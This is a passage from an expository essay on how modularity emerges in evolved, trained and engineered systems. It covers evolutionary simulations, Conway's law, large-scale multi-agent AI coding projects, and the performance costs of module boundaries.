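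Changing goals lead to modularity only if the subgoals stay the same. When Kashtan and Alon switched between random goals, the populations usually became neither modular nor good at either goal. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* cites work showing that the effect of changing goals also appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in some kinds of network.

### Why varying goals favour modules

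The 2009 model is simple enough to solve by hand. A system has two inputs and two outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The first output, for example, is $a_{11}$ times the first input plus $a_{12}$ times the second. The system's fitness is

$$F = F_0 - \varepsilon \sum a_{ij}^2 - (\text{squared error in the outputs})$$

where $F_0$ is the highest possible fitness and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, so strong links cost a little and wrong outputs cost a lot. The modular solution copies each input to its own output, which makes $a_{11} = 1$ and $a_{12} = 0$.

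Suppose the goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). The first output is correct whenever $a_{11} + a_{12} = 1$. The modular solution meets this condition with a penalty of $\varepsilon$, but setting both weights to 0.5 halves the penalty, so the best system for this goal alone mixes the inputs. Now add a second goal, which turns (1, −1) into (1, −1). This requires $a_{11} - a_{12} = 1$, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are 1 and 0. The second goal alone would also favour a mixture, but alternating between the two goals pushes the system towards the modular solution.

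The same equations explain the speedup. Kashtan and colleagues assume that each weight changes in proportion to the slope of the fitness function. Under the constant goal, the sum of the two weights approaches its final value at a rate of $4 + 2\varepsilon$, but their difference does so at only $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these rates are 4.02 and 0.02. If the goals alternate rapidly, both rates become $2 + 2\varepsilon$, or 2.02, so the slowest part of the process runs about 100 times faster.

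If the goals stop switching, the modules slowly disappear. A system that starts with weights of 1 and 0 and then faces only the first goal has weights of about 0.68 and 0.31 by time 50, and they continue towards 0.5 and 0.5. The penalty on strong links drives this change, so such a penalty can work against modules, depending on how it is measured.

When the goals alternate quickly enough, the system responds to their average and ends up in the same state as if it had to meet both goals at once. In this model, then, changes over time matter only because they impose more requirements. Varying goals also don't always favour modules. Kashtan and colleagues describe special cases in which one non-modular system satisfies all the goals, and evolution quickly reaches that system. The structure follows whatever the goals have in common. The model is also linear and has none of the local peaks that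 trap designers in NK models.

### Connections that cost something

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, objected that nobody knows how many natural environments change modularly, or whether they do so often enough to matter. They tested another explanation, which goes back to the neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899. Connections between parts use material and energy and cause delays, so a system that limits them may become modular as a side effect.

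They evolved networks with eight inputs, acting as a tiny retina with four pixels on each side. The task was to detect whether both sides contained an "object", defined as one of a set of patterns. Each population of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations with this goal held constant, and the researchers repeated each experiment 50 times. In one version, selection depended only on accuracy over all 256 possible images. In the other, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, but only 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the medians for the best network from each run, the share of runs with separate modules for the two sides, and the time the networks took to adapt to a related goal.

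| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The cost made the networks more accurate and more modular, perhaps because they had fewer connections to tune. In 44 per cent of runs, though, the modules didn't match the two sides of the retina, so a high Q doesn't guarantee that a network's modules match the parts of its task.

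Clune and colleagues then searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone doesn't produce modules. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, those with lower costs tended to be more modular. The researchers also made mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one. This neither reduced the number of connections nor produced modules, so the networks needed selection against connections.

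The connection cost raised modularity even on a task with no natural parts, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were black. These networks were less modular than those evolved on the original task, but more modular than those selected for accuracy alone. So connection costs can create modules that don't correspond to any division in the problem.

On the retina task, varying the goal at the best rate made networks about as modular as the connection cost did with a constant goal. When the goal changed more slowly, the connection cost worked better, and the two pressures together produced more modularity than either did alone. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs might create the first modules, and selection for adaptability might then strengthen them. Selection for adaptability can't act until there is enough modularity to speed up adaptation.

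In later simulations from *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), networks with a connection cost evolved modules nested inside larger modules, like the subassemblies in Hora's watches. Networks without the cost did not, even on tasks with nested parts. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) cites similar findings for the communication networks on computer chips, which became more modular as designers gave cost more weight in the score.

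### Mutations that shrink links

Most simulations mutate a link by adding a random number to its strength. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) argues that real mutations act more like multiplication. Mutations change the binding energy between molecules, and interaction strength depends exponentially on that energy, so adding to the energy multiplies the strength.

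The two rules affect weak links differently. Multiplying a link of strength 0.01 by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 leaves it between 0.005 and 0.015. Adding a typical random number from Friedlander and colleagues' simulations, around 0.05 in size, makes it several times stronger or reverses its sign. Under multiplication, a link that becomes weak therefore tends to stay weak. Multiplication also weakens links more easily than it strengthens them, because halving a link is as likely as multiplying it by 1.5, but undoing a halving takes a doubling, which is less likely.

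Friedlander and colleagues tested both rules on networks with three layers: inputs, intermediate nodes and outputs. A goal was modular if each group of inputs affected only its own group of outputs. A network could meet a modular goal without being modular itself. For example, a network can copy two inputs to two outputs through two separate chains of links, each link with strength 1. It can also connect every input to both intermediate nodes and both of those to every output, with strengths of 0.71 and −0.71 chosen so that the unwanted signals cancel. There are infinitely many such mixed solutions.

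Populations reached high fitness under both mutation rules, but the networks became modular only when mutations multiplied link strengths. This happened with a fixed goal and no penalty for connections. Very strict selection, however, left networks too little room to vary for their links to shrink towards zero, so they stayed non-modular.

This seems to conflict with Clune and colleagues' finding that extra deletions don't produce modules. The simulations differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that a deleted link in Clune's networks could come back at full strength, since new links had a strength of at least 1. In Friedlander's networks, a weak link needed a long series of favourable mutations to recover.

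### Doing several things at once

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes a cause of modularity that suits the development of bodies. The genes that divide a fly's body into segments form a robust module, but the demands on those segments probably haven't kept fluctuating. During development, however, the same genes do have to produce different results in different parts of the body.

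One set of simulations used networks of 10 genes that switch each other on and off. In each of 200 populations, selection first favoured networks that could produce one pattern of active genes. After 500 generations, it began to favour networks that could produce this pattern from some starting conditions and a second pattern from others. The two patterns were the same for half the genes and opposite for the other half.

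Modularity rose in most populations, in one example from Q = 0.18 to 0.39. The genes that kept their state tended to form one module and the genes that changed formed another, because links between the groups made it harder to keep one group steady while the other switched. When every gene had to change between patterns, modularity didn't rise, although the networks still learned both patterns. Adding a third pattern, which split the genes into smaller groups, raised modularity further. Networks also learned a new pattern much faster if it combined the states of existing modules than if it was random.

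Unlike the gains from varying goals, these gains lasted without further change for at least 10,000 more generations, as long as selection favoured both patterns. This fits the linear model, in which meeting two goals at once has the same effect as alternating rapidly between them.

The result may not carry over to every kind of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts evolving against parasites, with a target that alternated over time and gene interactions that could have any strength. Modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings tested, even when only half the genes took part in the coevolution.

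### Evidence from bacteria

If varying goals produce modules in nature, organisms in changeable environments should be more modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) tested this on 117 species of bacteria. It represented each species' metabolism as a network, with chemicals as nodes and reactions as links. It then ranked six types of habitat by how much conditions vary, from the very stable inside of a host's body to soil.

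Modularity rose with variability (correlation 0.63). Bacteria in variable habitats also have larger networks, which could explain some of this. The correlation was 0.59 when the researchers reduced every network to 60 chemicals, but only 0.24 (p = 0.02) when they controlled for size statistically, which means that variability accounts for about 6 per cent of the remaining differences in modularity. The ranking was also partly a matter of judgement, and the top-ranked group, soil, had only three species.

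The bacterium *E. coli* moves between animal guts and the outside world, and has separate pathways for making histidine (an amino acid) and purines (components of DNA). It may need either pathway without the other, depending on what its surroundings supply. Its relative *Buchnera* lives permanently inside aphids and always has to make histidine for them. In *Buchnera*, the two pathways have partly fused, and many of their genes serve both. This is what the simulations predict when a goal stops varying, although a single pair of species can't establish the cause.

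In *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, Takemoto (2013) repeated the statistical analysis with newer data and couldn't conclude that variable habitats increase modularity. He attributed the earlier result mainly to missing information about metabolic reactions. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* cites a study of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, that also found no link. The paper also notes that causation could run the other way, because species with modular networks might adapt more easily and spread to more varied habitats.

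The evidence from nature is therefore much weaker than the evidence from simulations. The simulations show that varying goals can produce modules, but not how often this has happened in nature.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

Neural networks also acquire their structure without anyone arranging the parts. They are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that most reduces the error. Early studies conflicted on whether training produces modules. Clune and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Jacobs and Jordan in which a network became more modular when training also minimised the length of its connections, and a 2001 study by Bullinaria in which other learning algorithms didn't reproduce this result.

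The linear model above is equivalent to training a very small network with one layer of weights. Its weights follow the slope of the fitness function just as a trained network's weights follow the slope of the error, and its cost term is the same as weight decay, a common training method that penalises the sum of the squared weights. The model therefore helps explain when to expect modules. Training mixes the inputs when there are too few examples to determine the weights, and separates them when there are enough examples of a task that has separate parts.

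With two layers of weights, more examples are not enough. The two networks that copy two inputs, one with separate chains and one with mixed signals, give the same output for every possible input, so no example can distinguish them. A penalty on the weights may or may not do so, depending on its form:

| Penalty | Separate chains | Mixed signals |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.7 |
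| Number of connections | 4 | 8 |

Weight decay penalises the two networks equally, whereas a penalty on absolute weights or on the number of connections favours the modular one. This is consistent with the results of Clune and colleagues, who got modules by penalising either the number or the length of connections. Real networks are nonlinear, which may favour one arrangement over another even without a penalty, so the calculation is only a guide to what training will do.

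Varying goals might also help, but the paper on learning new skills notes that it is unclear how to design training problems whose goals vary modularly. Whether a language model's weights form modules is a separate question from whether it writes modular programs. A network without clear modules can still write modular code, much as a person can without knowing how their own brain is organised.

### Which of these pressures act on an AI designer

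Many of the simulated populations became modular even though none had a working memory. Limited cognition is therefore not necessary for modularity, and a designer without that limit may still produce modular designs. But selection for accuracy on one constant goal mostly produced tangled designs, which is a reason for concern. The outcome for an AI designer depends on which of these conditions it works under.

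A coding agent that tries many versions of a program and keeps the one that scores best on a set of tests is close to the constant-goal case. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit came from such a search. Most commercial software is different, because many of the changes customers ask for recombine existing subgoals. An invoicing program may have to show its totals in a web shop, and later in a tax report. Each request reuses the price calculation and changes what happens to the result, much as Kashtan and Alon kept the XORs and changed the final step.

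Varying requirements alone don't reproduce the experiment, though. In the simulations, tangled circuits lost out over many generations to rivals that adapted faster. A company usually has one version of its program, and if that version is tangled, there may be no rival to replace it. AI agents would face the same pressure as the circuits if developers trained or chose them by how well their programs handle a long series of changes. Rewarding agents only for completing single tasks doesn't create that pressure. But unlike evolution, an agent can read the plans for a program and prepare for the changes they mention.

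Programs also have to do many things at once, the condition that Espinosa-Soto and Wagner studied. An online shop, for example, shows prices, takes payments and sends receipts, and must keep some data the same while other data changes. This pressure doesn't depend on predicting the future, and tests can detect when one function interferes with another. It therefore seems the most likely of the evolutionary pressures to act on an AI agent, even one working on a single task.

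The penalty for adding connections depends on what the agent is designing. On a chip, a long wire takes up space and delays the signal, whoever designed it. In software, a call from one file to another takes the computer almost no time, so running the program creates little pressure to avoid links. But the agent uses tokens to follow those links, and opening a 200-line file to see what a call does takes about 2,000. Tangled programs therefore take more tokens to work on, but this affects the design only if someone counts those tokens when judging the design.

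The mutation results concern the kinds of change a search tends to make, whatever its goal. Language models propose changes that resemble the human code they learned from, instead of mutating code at random. Most of that code has at least some modules, which probably gives the models a stronger bias towards modules than any mutation rule in the simulations. This bias may not last if people put a model inside a long automated search that keeps every change that improves a fixed score. Kashtan and colleagues' modular systems lost their structure once the goal stopped varying, through many small changes that each improved the score.

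## Dividing work among people and among AI agents

The pressures described so far would act even on a designer working alone. But most large systems have many designers, and two people who build connected parts have to agree on how those parts will fit together. The programmer Melvin Conway thought these agreements shape the whole design. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), he wrote that organisations that design systems are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication structures" inside them. Programmers now call this Conway's law.

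Conway argued that if two parts of a system work together, the groups that designed them must have negotiated an interface, and if the parts don't interact, the groups had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the parts and their links should therefore match a diagram of the groups and their conversations, once the parts designed by each group are merged into a single point. In one of his examples, an organisation had eight people to write two compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. It assigned five to the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three to the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

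A match between team size and number of phases doesn't show which caused the other. The organisation had assigned its eight people after estimating how hard each compiler would be, so the harder one might have needed more phases whoever wrote it. Conway's argument that the organisation was the cause also assumes that many designs could meet the same requirement. A team can then find only the designs that fit the conversations it is able to have. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis.

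### The cost of talking

A conversation takes up the time of everyone in it, and Conway pointed out that the number of possible conversations between pairs of people is roughly half the square of the number of people. Suppose every pair on a project needs to talk for half an hour a week. Each person on a team of ten then spends four and a half hours a week talking, and each person on a team of 81 spends 40 hours, which is a full working week.

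Managers deal with this by restricting who talks to whom. Eighty people could work in ten groups of eight, with one leader in each group who also talks to the other leaders. Ordinary members then spend three and a half hours a week talking and leaders spend eight, and the project needs 325 regular conversations instead of 3,160. Only 45 of these cross a group boundary, and everything one group needs to know about another's work has to pass through them. The groups therefore have a strong reason to keep the links between the parts they build few and simple, which makes the system nearly decomposable.

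This reason for modularity would apply even with much more memory, because a programmer who could remember every line of a program would still have to find out what a colleague decided this morning.

### Testing Conway's law

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compared pairs of programs that did the same job but came from very different organisations. One program in each pair came from an open-source community, whose volunteers work in many places and mostly never meet, and the other from a firm or small team whose members worked closely together. The researchers recorded which source files call functions in which others, and used this to calculate each program's propagation cost, the share of the system that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect, on average.

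| Product | Open-source community | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux (larger version) | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (smaller version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
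| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

In every pair, the close-knit team's program had the higher propagation cost, by a factor of 2.3 to 6. (The paper's abstract gives a factor of up to eight, but no pair differs by that much.) The number of direct links doesn't explain the gap. Gnumeric had a slightly larger share of the possible direct links between its files than StarCalc did, but less than half the propagation cost.

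Gnumeric was also the least modular of the open-source programs, and MacCormack and colleagues looked into why. One person had made almost 40 per cent of the recorded changes, and four people about 70 per cent. In the Apache web server, a more typical open-source project, the top four had made less than 25 per cent. Gnumeric's developers were thus more like a small team than a scattered community, which fits Conway's law. The researchers also considered that spreadsheets might need a more integral design, and StarCalc's score, the highest in the table, is consistent with that.

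The study can't establish that distance between developers caused the modularity. Volunteers may join only projects they can understand a piece at a time, and the study included only successful projects, so tangled ones that failed to attract anyone would be missing. Many open-source projects also started later than their commercial rivals, so their developers could learn from those rivals. The sample is small, and nobody checked that the paired programs had equivalent features.

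Still, a "handful" of programmers at one site wrote MyBooks, in which changing an average file could affect nearly half the others. So human memory limits don't stop a small group that talks freely from building quite tangled software.

In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether the ties between people match the links between the parts they work on. Of the 50 studies that looked for such a match in firms and industries, 70 per cent found it, 22 per cent found it in part and 8 per cent did not. In open collaborative projects, which mostly produced software, only 5 of 18 studies found a clear match and 10 found none.

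Another 64 studies examined whether firms do better when the two structures match, and some reported more than one result. Matched organisations did well in 21 studies and badly in 6, while unmatched ones did well in 13 and badly in 10. In 20, firms did well with a partial match, usually because they kept up their knowledge of parts that they left others to build. Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers prefer to study successful firms, so these counts are weak evidence of how often each approach fails.

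The unmatched organisations that did badly had mostly divided the work before they understood how the parts interacted. A written interface can replace conversation only when the people writing it know what to specify. Chrysler, for instance, gave a supplier written interface specifications for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two firms started again with face-to-face meetings and daily phone calls.

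Contributors to open projects can often coordinate without conversation or strict boundaries because they can see and change the whole program. Colfer and Baldwin describe programming contests in which competitors could copy and modify one another's entries, and the winning program was a tangle of code from dozens of people. They also describe contributors who coordinate through the program by looking at its current state, making a change and seeing what happens. Biologists call this stigmergy, and ants do something similar when they follow other ants' trails.

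Coordinating this way still requires loosely coupled parts. Colfer and Baldwin argue that it works only when contributors can choose what to do without asking one another, so a change to one part must not spread far. Their review is therefore compatible with the matched pairs, because open-source programs can have low propagation costs even when no module belongs to a particular group.

### Copies that don't share a context

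Copies of one language model have an advantage over human colleagues because they learned the same things in training. They don't have to explain a programming language to one another, and they are likely to make similar guesses when their instructions leave something open. But each copy has its own context. If one copy decides that a function will return prices in cents, the others find out only by reading a message, a note or the code.

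Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that context limits constrain AI agents much as bounded rationality constrains people, so developers should make groups of agents reliable through organisation as well as training. His evidence is 474 document-writing tasks with no control group. Two large software projects provide better evidence of how limited communication affects agents that write code together.

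In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. The code it generates is slow, and the compiler still relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

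Carlini gave the agents almost no way to talk to one another. Each worked on its own copy of the program in an isolated environment. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file that named the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the program that tracked versions of the code, made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and a new session began with an empty context. No agent was in charge. The agents kept notes on progress and failed approaches for later sessions to read.

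This worked well as long as the work came in separate pieces. At first, each agent picked a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. Then the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, which Carlini describes as "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

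Carlini solved the problem by dividing the kernel's files between two compilers. His test program compiled most of them with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files. But some pairs of files failed together even though they worked separately, and the agents needed another technique to find them.

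Carlini had to divide the work among the agents. He split up the tests and the kernel's files rather than the parts of the compiler, and any agent could edit any part of the compiler. This was more like an open-source project with temporary contributors than a firm with permanent teams, so there was no lasting organisation for the compiler's structure to reflect.

The narrow channels between the agents did affect the code. Carlini says that code written by language models often reimplements existing functions, and he assigned one agent to merge duplicates. Another criticised the overall design and made structural changes. Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones, even after he had introduced stricter automatic checks. This could be because the code was highly coupled or because the agents didn't understand it well enough, and Carlini reports no measurement that would distinguish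 the two explanations.

### Hundreds of agents at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried much larger groups. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that his team first gave all the agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock so that no two agents could claim the same task. But agents held locks too long, failed to release them or changed the file without a lock. Twenty agents ended up doing the work of two or three.

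The team then replaced the locks with a rule that an agent's update would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish, and work went on for long periods without progress.

Dividing the agents into roles solved most of these problems. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Worker agents each completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin's team also tried an integrator agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

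With this system, the agents spent about a week writing a web browser, producing more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Lin later told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of Cursor's follow-up post, reports that the system reached around 1,000 saved changes an hour and that the team tolerated some errors to keep up that pace. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works". Willison (2026) tried it and reported, in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that it ran and displayed pages mostly correctly, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign floating near Google's search button.

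Planners reduce the number of communication channels. If 2,000 agents could all talk to one another, there would be almost two million channels. In a tree where each agent talks only to the planner above it, there are 1,999. But a worker can't ask another worker how a function behaves. It has to rely on its task description and the code, so the planner must find tasks that hardly affect one another.

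Lin doesn't mention restructuring the browser's code to make such tasks easier to find. He credits the new roles and, even more, the wording of the agents' instructions. He says that hundreds of workers made changes at the same time with minimal conflicts, but this is weak evidence that the code was modular, because git reports a conflict only when two changes touch the same or neighbouring lines. Two agents can edit different files without any conflict and still break each other's work.

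### Why larger groups need more separation

Carlini's kernel problem and Lin's locks both left many agents waiting for, or repeating, work that only one of them could usefully do. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect. If a share $s$ of the work can't be split, then $n$ equally fast agents finish the job faster than a single agent by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

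| Share of work that can't be split | Speed-up with 16 agents | Speed-up with 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 10 |
| 1% | 13.9 | 95 |

Lin's 20 agents produced only as much as two or three would, as if between 30 and 47 per cent of their work couldn't be split. With that much indivisible work, adding more agents would barely increase output.

Reducing the share of the work that can't be split from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes a group of 16 about twice as fast and a group of 2,000 almost ten times as fast. People who run very large groups of agents therefore have more to gain from independent parts than managers of ordinary-sized human teams. The formula leaves out time spent on communication and duplicated work, which would probably slow large groups of agents even further when the parts of a program depend heavily on each other.

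However, the benefit comes from independent tasks, and modular code is only one way to get them. Carlini's agents had independent tasks because of a cleverly designed test. With enough such tests, a developer could keep many agents busy on a fairly tangled program, at least until their fixes began to interfere with one another.

### One agent, or agents that share more

The pressure would disappear if one agent did all the work, but that takes longer. Carlini's 16 agents worked for two weeks, so a single agent at the same pace would have needed 32 weeks, or perhaps fewer because the group wasted some effort on duplicate fixes. Cursor first tried to build a browser with a single agent, but the task overwhelmed it, according to Plushcap's summary.

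A single agent on a long project also has to pass information between sessions, through the summaries and notes that each session leaves for the next. Carlini told his agents to keep detailed notes because they spent significant time getting oriented at the start of each session. Working in sequence keeps two agents from making incompatible decisions at the same moment, but a later session can still misunderstand an earlier one, much as Chrysler's supplier misunderstood the specification.

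Neither problem arises for a program small enough to finish in one session. If AI agents behave like the close-knit human teams in the matched pairs, such programs could be quite tangled, and so might the inside of each module in a larger system.

Agents could also share much more than they do now. In the compiler project, they produced 140 million tokens of output, about 70,000 per session, but the finished program contains only about a million tokens, assuming ten tokens a line. The rest must have been reasoning, commands, notes and code that the agents later replaced, and most of it never reached the other agents. Reading everything the other 15 agents wrote during a session would have taken each agent about 1.05 million tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold. Reading the work of three other agents would take only 210,000. Sharing more could therefore let a few agents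 work almost as one designer and build larger modules, but a group of hundreds would still have to divide the system.

A program can also copy one agent's whole context into ten others, which is impossible with people. All ten then begin with all the information the first one had, including its reasons for dividing the work as it did. This should prevent many of the misunderstandings that come from a short task description. But the copies start to diverge as soon as they make separate decisions, so copying helps most with short tasks.

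Developers may sometimes want to limit what agents share. In Waites's system, one agent checks a draft against its sources, while another judges the argument without seeing them, so that the sources can't influence its judgement. Similarly, an agent reviewing code may repeat the author's mistake if it has read the author's reasoning.

Groups of agents are much easier to reorganise than groups of people. Conway thought designs copy organisations because organisations are slow to change, and he recommended keeping organisations lean and flexible because the first design is almost never the best. A planner can replace one group of worker agents with another within minutes, so the organisation can change to fit the design. This weakens the tendency for a system to preserve an outdated division of labour, although agents working at the same time still need parts with few links between them. Giving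 agents permanent roles, such as one group for the database and another for the screens, would probably bring that tendency back.

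## What module boundaries cost, and designs that do without them

Large groups of agents need modules to avoid interfering with one another's work, but the best modular design for a job is usually slower, heavier or larger than the best integral one. A designer who could manage without modules might drop them to avoid these losses, so it matters how large the losses are and where they occur.

### Where the losses come from

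Module boundaries cause repeated work. In an invoicing program, the file that calculates prices might check that a product code is valid, and the file that adds up the totals might check it again, because neither programmer can rely on the other's check. Boundaries can also add conversions. If the price file keeps amounts as whole cents but passes them on as text such as "€12.50", the computer has to turn every amount into text and then back into a number.

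Module boundaries can also keep parts from sharing structure, heat or memory. Older cars had a body mounted on a steel frame that carried the load. In most modern cars the body carries the load itself, which saves weight but makes it harder to put a different body on the same car. A supermarket that runs its refrigerators and its heating as separate systems pays to heat the building while discarding heat from the refrigerators. A graphics processor with its own memory needs a copy of data that the main processor already has.

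The more modules a system has, the more it can save by having them share resources. Suppose a program has 25 modules, each of which needs 100 megabytes of memory on average, with a standard deviation of 40. If each module reserves enough for three standard deviations above its average, the program reserves 25 × 220 = 5,500 megabytes. If the modules share one pool and their needs vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is only $40\sqrt{25} = 200$, so a pool with the same margin needs 2,500 + 600 = 3,100 megabytes. Separate reservations take 77 per cent more. Baldwin and Clark's option model has a similar square root, which makes separate modules valuable there but favours sharing here. If all the modules need the most memory at the same moment, sharing saves nothing.

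Heydari and colleagues add other drawbacks, including the work of developing interfaces and standards, losses and noise where parts meet, and products that end up too similar to one another. They argue that modularity hurts performance most when a system has little margin.

### Signals and power

Daniel Whitney, an engineer at MIT, explained in *Why Mechanical Design Cannot Be Like VLSI Design* (1996) why these losses are much worse for some products than for others. VLSI (very-large-scale integration) puts huge numbers of transistors on one chip. The parts of a digital chip exchange signals that matter only for the information they carry, whereas the parts of an engine or a gearbox exchange power.

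An electrical example shows why this matters. A source has an internal resistance $R_s$ and feeds a load with resistance $R_L$. Writing $r$ for $R_L/R_s$, the load receives a share $r/(1+r)$ of the source's voltage, and the power it receives, as a share of the most the source could deliver, is

$$\frac{4r}{(1+r)^2}$$

The last column of the table shows how far the voltage at the load falls when someone connects a second, identical load beside it.

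| $R_L / R_s$ | Share of the source's voltage | Share of the maximum power | Voltage drop when a second load joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 33% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 33% |

A designer who only needs to pass on a signal can choose the top row. The load gets almost the full voltage, and adding another load changes almost nothing, so designers can connect such parts without recalculating how each one behaves. Delivering power means moving towards the bottom row, where every part affects the others. Digital chips therefore give up little by having strict interfaces, while a car's engine, gearbox and wheels have to suit one another.

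Whitney also points out that machines that carry a lot of power produce side effects such as heat, vibration and wear, which spread to neighbouring parts whether or not the drawings show a connection. An engineer can therefore test a gear on its own and still not know whether it will survive in a particular gearbox. Mechanical designers often respond by giving one part several jobs, which saves weight but makes the part hard to change.

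The contrast has become less clear since 1996. Modern processors produce so much heat that designers can't run every block at full speed at once, so a shared temperature limit now constrains even blocks that exchange only signals. Electronics has also become more integrated in other ways. Heydari and colleagues cite the system on a chip, which combines parts that used to be separate, and they count some analog circuits, along with pipes, among the few fully integral products. How well modularity works therefore depends on whether the parts exchange power or signals, and on how much performance designers can give up. A more capable designer can calculate the interactions between parts more accurately but can't remove them.

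The few available measurements of real products fit this account. In *Degree of Modularity in Engineering Systems and Products with Technical and Business Constraints*, Hölttä-Otto and de Weck (2007) calculated the share of filled cells in each product's design structure matrix and an index based on the matrix's singular values. The index doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand where the modules are. In two pairs of products that did the same job, the lighter version was more integral. Two pairs can't establish that weight limits caused the difference, and the researchers only presumed that the lighter products were integral in order to save mass. They also compared 15 products with random matrices of the same size and density, and concluded that technology makes some products inherently less modular than others.

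### One calculation in seven versions

Digital chips can be modular with little loss of efficiency, but the layers in the software that runs on them often make it much slower. Charles Leiserson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on a computer with 18 processor cores. They started with a few lines of Python and rewrote the program six times.

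| Version | Time (seconds) | Speed-up over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| C, using all the cores | 69.8 | 366 |
| Splitting the tables into blocks that fit the fast memory | 3.80 | 6,727 |
| Letting the compiler use instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.10 | 23,224 |
| Choosing those instructions by hand | 0.41 | 62,806 |

Rewriting the program cut the calculation's running time from seven hours to less than half a second. Moving from Python to C made it 47 times faster by removing a layer of software, the interpreter, which carries out a Python program's instructions one at a time. Fitting the program to the hardware made it about 1,300 times faster again. Most programming languages hide the number of cores, the size of the fast memory and the special instructions, so that the same program runs on any computer. The fastest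 version depends on all of these, so it would need changes to run well, or at all, on a different kind of processor.

The calculation needs 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion. If a program crossed a boundary for every multiplication and each crossing took 100 nanoseconds, the crossings alone would take almost two hours. Handing over both tables and getting the result back in a single crossing would add only 100 nanoseconds. Python programmers normally cross once, by calling a library that contains a fast version of the calculation. This keeps their own programs short and modular and gives them most of the speed.

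The figure of 62,806 therefore measures how much boundaries slow the innermost part of a calculation. Matrix multiplication is also unusually regular, and an invoicing program that spends most of its time waiting for a database would gain far less.

Leiserson and colleagues expected most gains of this kind to come from inside large components controlled by a single organisation, because that organisation can change both sides of a boundary and keep the benefit. AI agents that make rewriting easier would help most in the same places, as they did with Bun.

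### Circuits that came from a search

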